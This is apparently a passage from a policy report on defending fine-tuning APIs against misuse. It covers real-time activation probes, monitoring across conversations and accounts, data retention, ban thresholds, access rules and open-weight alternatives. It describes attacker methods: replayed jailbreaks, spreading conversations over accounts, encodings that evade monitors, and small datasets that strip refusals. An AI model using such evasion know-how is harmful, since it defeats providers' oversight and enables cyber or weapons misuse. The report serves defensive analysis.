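The most detailed recent comparison is *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, by Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at the American developer Reflection AI. They trained a probe on long sessions in which a model used software tools as an agent. An automated process divided the sessions into requests, actions and explanations, and labeled over a million of these as harmful or harmless. The probe also keeps a running memory from token to token, so earlier parts of the session can affect its score.

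At thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a Chinese language model reading the text, caught 72.7%. The probe flagged 5.4% of the harmless sessions in the test set, which was deliberately difficult, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, which had specialized training in cyber misuse. On short, separate requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe at low false positive rates.

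Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against their model. The estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but 16 of 88 harmful behaviors still had at least one successful attack that the probe missed. The attacker designed those attacks without feedback from the probe, so the result is little evidence of how well the probe would work against an attacker that adapts to it.

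To block harmful text before the user sees it, the provider has to hold each token until the probe has scored it. With 64 users at once and the probe sharing a GPU with the model, this lengthened the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds and cut total output by 4.8%. Giving the probe its own GPU reduced the loss of output to 0.6%. Most customers would hardly notice such delays, so a provider has little reason to leave this kind of monitoring until later.

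### Linking conversations, jobs and accounts

All these monitors can miss patterns across conversations if they judge each one separately. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI executive gave the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could come from an honest administrator, but together they might reveal a planned attack.

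Linking conversations also makes a weak monitor more useful. Suppose a monitor flags 20% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. A single flag is poor evidence, but an attacker who has 100 harmful conversations should collect about 20 flags, while an honest customer who has 100 harmless ones should collect about one. If the provider investigates every account with six or more flags, it will catch almost every such attacker while investigating only about 0.05% of honest customers.

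This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, and for some customers they won't be. A security firm might trigger a false alarm in 10% of its conversations, and would then reach six flags about 94% of the time. The provider could check what such a customer does and then set a higher threshold for it.

An attacker can also spread 100 conversations over 20 accounts, so that no account has more than five. With a standard model, the attacker needs only more accounts, but with a fine-tuned model, each account also needs its own harmful fine-tuning job, because providers normally restrict a fine-tuned model to the customer that trained it. At the $2,560 per successful job calculated earlier, 20 jobs would cost about $51,000. Fine-tuning therefore gives the provider an advantage, because it can use the model's ID to link the attacker's conversations.

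The provider can also compare fine-tuning jobs across accounts. If a new account submits a near copy of a rejected file, that suggests the same person is trying again. Shared payment details or similar encodings can link accounts whose files look different. Similarity between files is weaker evidence when many customers train on the same public dataset, such as Alpaca.

### What the providers keep

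Monitoring that takes past activity into account requires stored records. According to OpenAI's guide to its data controls, the company normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These logs may contain prompts, answers and classifier outputs, and OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or to protect others from harm. It stores fine-tuning files and jobs until the customer deletes them.

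OpenAI approves some customers for "zero data retention", which keeps their prompts and answers out of the logs. This can cover ordinary chat requests, but not fine-tuning jobs or uploaded files, so OpenAI may have a customer's training file but none of the conversations with the resulting model. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

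Microsoft filters the prompts and answers of fine-tuned models in real time, as it does for standard models. A second system looks for recurring content or behavior that suggests abuse. If it finds any, it may select a sample of the customer's conversations for review, by AI models first and by employees if necessary. Customers approved for "modified abuse monitoring" are exempt from having their conversations stored for review or read by employees. Automated checks can still run during use, but without stored conversations Microsoft would find it much harder to detect patterns that emerge slowly.

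The conflict became public in 2026. From June 9, Anthropic required 30-day data retention for its most capable models, including for business customers whose data it had not previously retained. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. In a risk report quoted by Axios, the company said it expected the rule to be unpopular.

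Banks, hospitals and law firms had trouble using Anthropic's models because their own rules forbade the data retention that Anthropic required for monitoring. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that on September 2 Anthropic announced a system for keeping the monitoring data in cloud storage under the customer's control. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no retention. Anthropic still maintained that monitoring across sessions and accounts was valuable, partly because some of the misuse it had seen involved stolen customer credentials.

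OpenAI had announced a similar design, Private Safety Processing, two weeks earlier. OpenAI's existing safety systems for customers with zero data retention judged each interaction separately, according to the company's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The new design lets automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of an alert and can't read the conversations. The customer can investigate and choose to share more.

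This should work well when the customer is an honest company and the attacker is an employee or someone with a stolen password. It works less well when the customer is the attacker, because the attacker then controls the storage that holds the evidence. The provider would need a way to detect missing or altered records. It could also require ordinary retention for new fine-tuning customers and offer the private version to those it has vetted. OpenAI's data guide lists fine-tuning jobs themselves as ineligible for the version of the system that stores content on its own servers.

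### Rechecking old jobs and withdrawing models

A fine-tuning job that passed the provider's checks in January may look suspicious in March, after the provider has learned of a new encoding or improved its probe. By then, logs kept for 30 days no longer include the first conversations. The customer may also have deleted the training file, which OpenAI and Microsoft both allow. But an attacker has to keep the model to continue using it, so the provider can recheck any model still in use.

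Checking a fine-tuned model is much harder once its training file has been deleted, because an auditing agent uses the data to decide what to test. Methods that examine the weights would still work, and so would running a new probe on new conversations. A simple remedy would be to let customers delete a training file only if they also delete the model trained on it. Customers with strict privacy rules might object. For them, the provider could keep only the audit report, the scores, and fingerprints of the examples, which would reveal a near copy without storing the text. Even that might break a promise to delete customer data, depending on how the contract defines the data.

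When a recheck finds a harmful model, the provider can withdraw it. The provider should also examine the job's other checkpoints and any model the customer trained from them. Then it can search other accounts for similar files.

Withdrawing a model by mistake can break an honest customer's product without warning, so a provider may prefer to start with a milder response. Microsoft can slow down or suspend access when it detects severe or repeated abuse, and may ask a customer who has opted out of human review to accept it again. But if the possible harm is severe, the provider should suspend the model first and investigate afterwards, because it can't take back an answer the customer has already read.

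## Who should be allowed to fine-tune which model?

Screening, auditing and monitoring all start after a customer has sent something. Access rules apply earlier and determine who can submit a job, how often and on which model. These rules can make attacks slower, more expensive or less rewarding, but they can't be used to distinguish harmful data from harmless data. Every access rule also burdens honest customers to some extent.

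| Rule | What changes for an attacker | Which honest customers it burdens |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | A new account costs more | People without accepted documents, or with good reasons to stay anonymous |
| Account history | A new account takes longer to become useful | New customers |
| Limits on jobs | Each account allows fewer attempts | Customers who improve their data by trial and error |
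| Limits on training settings | Harmful data has less effect | Customers with large datasets or difficult tasks |
| Manual review | Fewer harmful jobs pass, and each attempt takes longer | Small firms, and anyone in a hurry |
| Older or weaker models only | A success is worth less | Customers who need the best model |
| Keeping the weights | The provider can still watch and withdraw the model | Customers who want to run the model themselves |

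Some of these rules do little on their own. For example, a ban hardly matters if the attacker can open another account in five minutes with a new email address.

### How many failures before a ban?

An identity check makes a ban harder to escape, because the attacker then needs someone else's documents or a stolen account. The provider still has to decide how many failed jobs to tolerate. If it closes an account after $k$ failures, the expected cost of one success is

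$$\frac{c}{q}+\frac{a}{1-(1-q)^k}$$

where $c$ is again the price of a job, $a$ the price of an account and $q$ the share of harmful jobs that pass. The bottom of the second fraction is the chance that an account produces a success before the provider closes it.

The table assumes that a job costs $120, an account costs $1,000 and 5% of harmful jobs get past the defence. It also assumes that each honest customer runs 20 jobs, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm.

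| Failures before the account closes | Attacker's expected cost per success | Honest customers who lose their account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $22,400 | 18% |
| 2 | $12,700 | 1.7% |
| 3 | $9,400 | 0.1% |
| 10 | $4,900 | Almost none |

Closing an account only after a second failure cuts the attacker's cost by less than half and lets nine in ten of the honest customers who would have lost their accounts keep them. That seems worthwhile for most models.

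The right-hand column is probably too optimistic, because false alarms tend to affect the same customers repeatedly. A customer like Ayala, who needed threatening text to train a threat classifier, could fail every time. Having a person review the account before closing it would help. The $1,000 is also an assumption, and there seems to be little public evidence on what a verified account costs an attacker.

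A ban can also hurt people who share an account with an attacker, such as the other users of an app built on the provider's models. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), apps and resellers can now label each request with an anonymized ID for the end user, so Google can act against that user without shutting down the whole project.

### Waiting periods and limits on jobs

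Some providers already use account history to decide who can fine-tune a model, though mainly to retire old services gradually. In February 2026, for example, Microsoft announced that it would keep offering fine-tuning of gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini to current customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*).

A waiting period delays an attacker more than it adds to their expenses. If a provider accepted fine-tuning jobs only from accounts at least 60 days old, an attacker could open 20 accounts today and wait. The provider would have two months to notice that the accounts shared payment details, but a start-up with a product to launch would have to wait just as long.

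Existing limits on jobs are too loose to stop many attacks. According to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, every project has a quota of at least one job at a time, with more on request. That still allows 24 attempts a day if each job takes an hour, which is roughly how long Fraser and colleagues' job took. To limit attempts, a provider has to count them over weeks. Such a limit would also burden honest customers, since OpenAI's *Model optimization* advises them to test the model, adjust the data and repeat.

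Microsoft pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job once training and grading have cost $5,000, but the customer can resume it immediately with no further cost limit. The pause protects customers from surprise bills but does little against attackers. AWS allows up to 20,000 prompts for reinforcement fine-tuning of its Nova models (*Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning*), but Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples to remove most of a model's refusals.

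Tighter size limits would still support training defences that weaken over many steps, provided that the limits apply to the combined size of all jobs that build on the same model. Google, for example, offers "continuous tuning" for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which lets customers resume training a model they have already fine-tuned.

### Approving customers individually

Microsoft offers reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 by invitation only, an arrangement it announced in May 2026. It tells interested customers to contact their account team. Reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, an older and smaller reasoning model, does not require an invitation.

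Requiring approval can make an attack take much more effort. The attacker needs months to build a convincing company, and a reviewer can ask why that company needs the model. The reviewer doesn't have to repeat the review for every job. If a review takes two hours at $100 an hour and the customer then runs 20 jobs, it adds $10 to the cost of each.

Large companies are more likely than small ones to have an account team to contact. In *Request*, a post on a Google forum, Austin asked which application process or team could give a small firm access to fine-tuning for Gemini 3.1. Another customer on the forum was running a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro for a Korean document-editing service. Google was due to retire that model, and the customer could see no clear way to move to a newer one. A provider that requires approval could at least publish its criteria and a deadline for its decision.

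Approval also does little against an attacker who steals an approved customer's password, so the provider still has to monitor the model in use.

Google offers Gemini 4 Carbon for cyber and Gemini 4 Neon for cyber only to customers whose defensive security work it has approved through its Fairwind Program. The models' technical names include "cyber-permissive", which suggests that they refuse fewer requests than the standard versions. OpenAI seems to have a similar system. It advises users of a cybersecurity model it is retiring to switch to "the most capable cyber model available to you", so which models a customer can use evidently depends on the customer.

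These rules determine who can use a model, not who can fine-tune one, but they could reduce legitimate demand for fine-tuning that weakens refusals. A security firm that can get a permissive model has less reason to train the refusals out of a standard one. The provider also knows exactly what it has released when it supplies the permissive model itself, which it can't know about a model that a customer has altered.

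Providers can relax such rules later. In November 2026, Google Cloud stopped requiring approval for AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA, and opened it to any project.

### How OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service

In August 2024, OpenAI let any developer on a paid plan fine-tune GPT-4o, then one of its best models. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) lists a price of $25 per million training tokens.

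OpenAI has since closed the service in stages. It barred newcomers on May 7, 2026. On July 2, it barred organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on January 6, 2027, it ended all new jobs.

OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned versions, on January 14, 2027. A customer who fine-tunes either model in the first days of that January can expect to use the result for little more than a week, though some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after the shutdown.

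OpenAI announced the GPT-4.1 shutdown on October 14, with only three months' notice. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. OpenAI's list of shutdowns doesn't include a reason for the shorter notice, and the date alone isn't evidence of a safety problem. Before the announcement, in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer told another to expect six months' notice. The second developer was worried that the money already spent on training would be wasted.

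OpenAI told developers by email that it was closing the fine-tuning service because newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better. It said that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so it sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). The quoted passage doesn't mention safety. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money, and someone in another thread suspected a shortage of computing power. OpenAI may have had further reasons, but there is no good basis for calling the closure a safety measure.

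OpenAI's explanation is plausible for many customers. When it launched GPT-4o fine-tuning, it showcased Genie, Cosine's software engineering assistant, which used a fine-tuned GPT-4o to score a record 43.8% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Newer general models have scored far higher without fine-tuning by customers.

The closure is the strictest possible access rule, because from January 6 no one, whether an attacker or a legitimate user, will be able to fine-tune a model through this route.

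### Who still fine-tunes closed models?

A customer who wants to fine-tune a closed model in December 2026 still has several options, but most are old or small models.

| Service | Closed models on offer | Who can fine-tune them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, among others | Active existing customers, until January 6, 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-5, by reinforcement | Invited customers |
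| Microsoft | o4-mini, by reinforcement | Customers generally |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Customers generally |
| Amazon | Several of Amazon's Nova models, including Nova 2 Lite | Customers generally |
| Amazon | Claude 3 Haiku, from Anthropic | Customers generally |

Google made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on November 20, 2026, ten days after releasing Gemini 4 Carbon, which it calls its frontier model for complex tasks. Its November announcements of the Gemini 4 models describe their features at length but don't mention fine-tuning. Google's customers can therefore fine-tune a recent model, but apparently not the newest.

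AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still lists only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, whose version number dates it to March 2024. None of these companies appears to let ordinary customers fine-tune the strongest closed model it sells.

This pattern limits what an attacker can gain even if every other defence fails. Missing one harmful fine-tuning job on a strong model could be very serious, while the same job on Claude 3 Haiku produces a model that probably contains less knowledge than many free ones. Weaker models are also worse at some methods attackers use to avoid monitoring. In Youstra and colleagues' tests, for example, the smallest Llama model couldn't reason in the encodings it had learned.

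For many customers, an older or smaller model is enough. OpenAI's guide lists getting a cheaper, faster model for a specific task as a main reason to fine-tune. Restricting fine-tuning to these models most affects firms with difficult problems, such as medical diagnosis or legal research, where a weaker model may not be good enough. Providers have published little about why they withhold fine-tuning from their newest models, and cost or engineering may matter more to them than misuse.

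### Tinker: fine-tuning models that are already public

Thinking Machines Lab, founded in 2025 by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, runs Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models. The customer writes a short training program and Tinker runs it across many GPUs. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* reports that the service launched in autumn 2025 as a closed test with a waiting list, offering Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models.

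New applicants to Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's fine-tuning service, had to wait for the company's approval, though groups at Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had already used it. BGR's *Tinker Is Thinking Machines Lab's First AI Product* suggests that this vetting could help prevent people from creating harmful models, but doesn't describe what applicants had to show. New services also use waiting lists when they lack capacity, so the vetting may not have been very strict.

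It didn't last long in any case. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025) dates the public opening to December 12, 2025. Thinking Machines Lab announced in *Tinker* that "Everybody can use Tinker now", and also added Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, to the service.

Thinking Machines Lab's current *Service Terms of Use* (2026) require accurate account details and forbid customers from hiding their identity or trading in API keys. The company may review how customers use the service, automatically or by hand, but doesn't have to. It can suspend an account immediately if the use looks fraudulent, breaks its rules or poses a security risk. These terms make it easier to remove an attacker once the company notices one, but they raise the price of a new account only if someone checks the account details.

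OpenAI and Microsoft test a fine-tuned model after training, before the customer can use it. Tinker has no such testing period because customers can query a model while it is still training. Unlike customers of the closed services, they can also download the weights of many models they have trained, after which Thinking Machines can't see the prompts or withdraw the model.

Withholding those weights would achieve less than it does for a closed provider, since anyone can download the original Llama or Kimi model. Downloads also benefit honest customers. A hospital can run the model on its own machines, and nobody can retire it with three months' notice, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1.

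Thinking Machines has since published the weights of its own model, Inkling, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that customers can also fine-tune it on Tinker. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids removing Inkling's safeguards to produce prohibited content. The company could enforce this rule on Tinker if it looked at the training data, but it would probably never find out if someone broke the rule on their own computer.

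### Why wouldn't an attacker just use an open-weight model?

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model faces no data screening, audits or bans. The AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples can undo the protections built into such a model within minutes. If the resulting model is good enough for the attacker's purpose, a fine-tuning API's defences only inconvenience honest customers.

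The objection is correct for many kinds of misuse. Anyone who wants abusive messages or crude propaganda can get them from an open-weight model, and no provider can prevent it. But a provider can protect the capabilities that its own model has and the best open-weight model lacks.

Suppose a fine-tuned closed model would be worth $10,000 to an attacker and an open-weight model $8,000, and that preparing the open-weight model costs $200. Using the open-weight model then gives the attacker a net gain of $7,800, so attacking the API is worthwhile only if it costs less than $2,200. If a better open-weight model worth $9,500 becomes available, that limit drops to $700. A defence that costs attackers $22,400 per success would be far stronger than needed to deter this attacker.

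If the open-weight model can't do the job at all, the limit is the full $10,000. It could be much higher for someone who wants to kill many people and doesn't measure success in money. Strict access rules are therefore most valuable for the few dangerous abilities that only closed models have.

In late 2026, the best open-weight models are probably some months behind the best closed ones in general ability. The gap varies by subject, and no single number measures it reliably. It may also be shrinking. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that researchers say China's embrace of open-weight models is closing its gap with the United States. The article also mentions a recent revelation that someone had used Claude, a closed model, in ways that could support work on biological weapons. So people still misuse closed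 models even though open-weight ones are available, although this case isn't evidence about fine-tuning.

Customers usually can't fine-tune the best closed models, so the relevant gap is between the closed models they can fine-tune and the best open-weight models. This is smaller than the gap between the best models of each kind. If open-weight models lag by $g$ months and a provider waits $d$ months before opening a model to fine-tuning, only about $g-d$ months of advantage are left to protect. GPT-5 was about nine months old when Microsoft announced invitation-only reinforcement fine-tuning for it. GPT-4.1 is now almost 20 months old and Claude 3 Haiku is 33 months old, and open-weight models have very likely caught up with both in general ability. Gemini 3.8 Flash is probably one of the models in the table above for which careful screening is most useful.

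Before opening a model to customers for fine-tuning, a provider could have a red team fine-tune it and the best open-weight model on the same harmful data, then compare how much each helps with a dangerous task. If the closed model offers no extra help, the provider could accept any paying customer and rely on ordinary screening. If it offers a lot of extra help with biology, for example, the provider could require approval and close monitoring until open-weight models reach the same level. The provider would need to repeat the test every few months, and the results could justify looser or stricter rules.

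Running a trillion-weight model takes expensive hardware and some skill, and many would-be attackers have neither. Services like Tinker make it much easier for everyone. Their checks therefore matter even though the models are public, at least against attackers who couldn't run the models themselves.

### The case for letting more people in

Much of what we know about the weaknesses of fine-tuning APIs comes from outsiders who paid to use them. Qi et al., Davies et al., Egler et al. and Fraser et al. all fine-tuned OpenAI's models through its API. Research groups that had never used the service can no longer do this kind of work there.

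A provider could give researchers special access, but it would then be choosing its own critics, and they might not face the same checks as ordinary customers. Ideally, approved researchers would use normal accounts and go through all the usual checks. The provider would agree in advance not to ban them for what they find, as Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer does with its red team.

Small firms have a different reason to want access, because fine-tuning can save them money by replacing the long instructions and examples they would otherwise send with every request. At $2 per million tokens, an extra 2,000 tokens in each of a million requests costs $4,000, which a small company is more likely to notice than a large one. Providers have reduced this advantage by charging less for repeated text, which supports OpenAI's claim that prompts are now cheaper. But fine-tuning also lets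 customers use more examples than fit in one request.

When a closed provider turns these firms away, some will move to open-weight models. Axios reports growing demand for these models from companies that want cheaper AI they can customize. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of the AI company Arize, who says a small group of firms with their own specialists and GPUs is training models more than ever, while everyone else relies on prompts and tools. Firms without such specialists are probably the least able to notice when harmless training data has weakened a model's refusals. On a well-run fine-tuning API, the provider would test for this before the firm released the model to its users.
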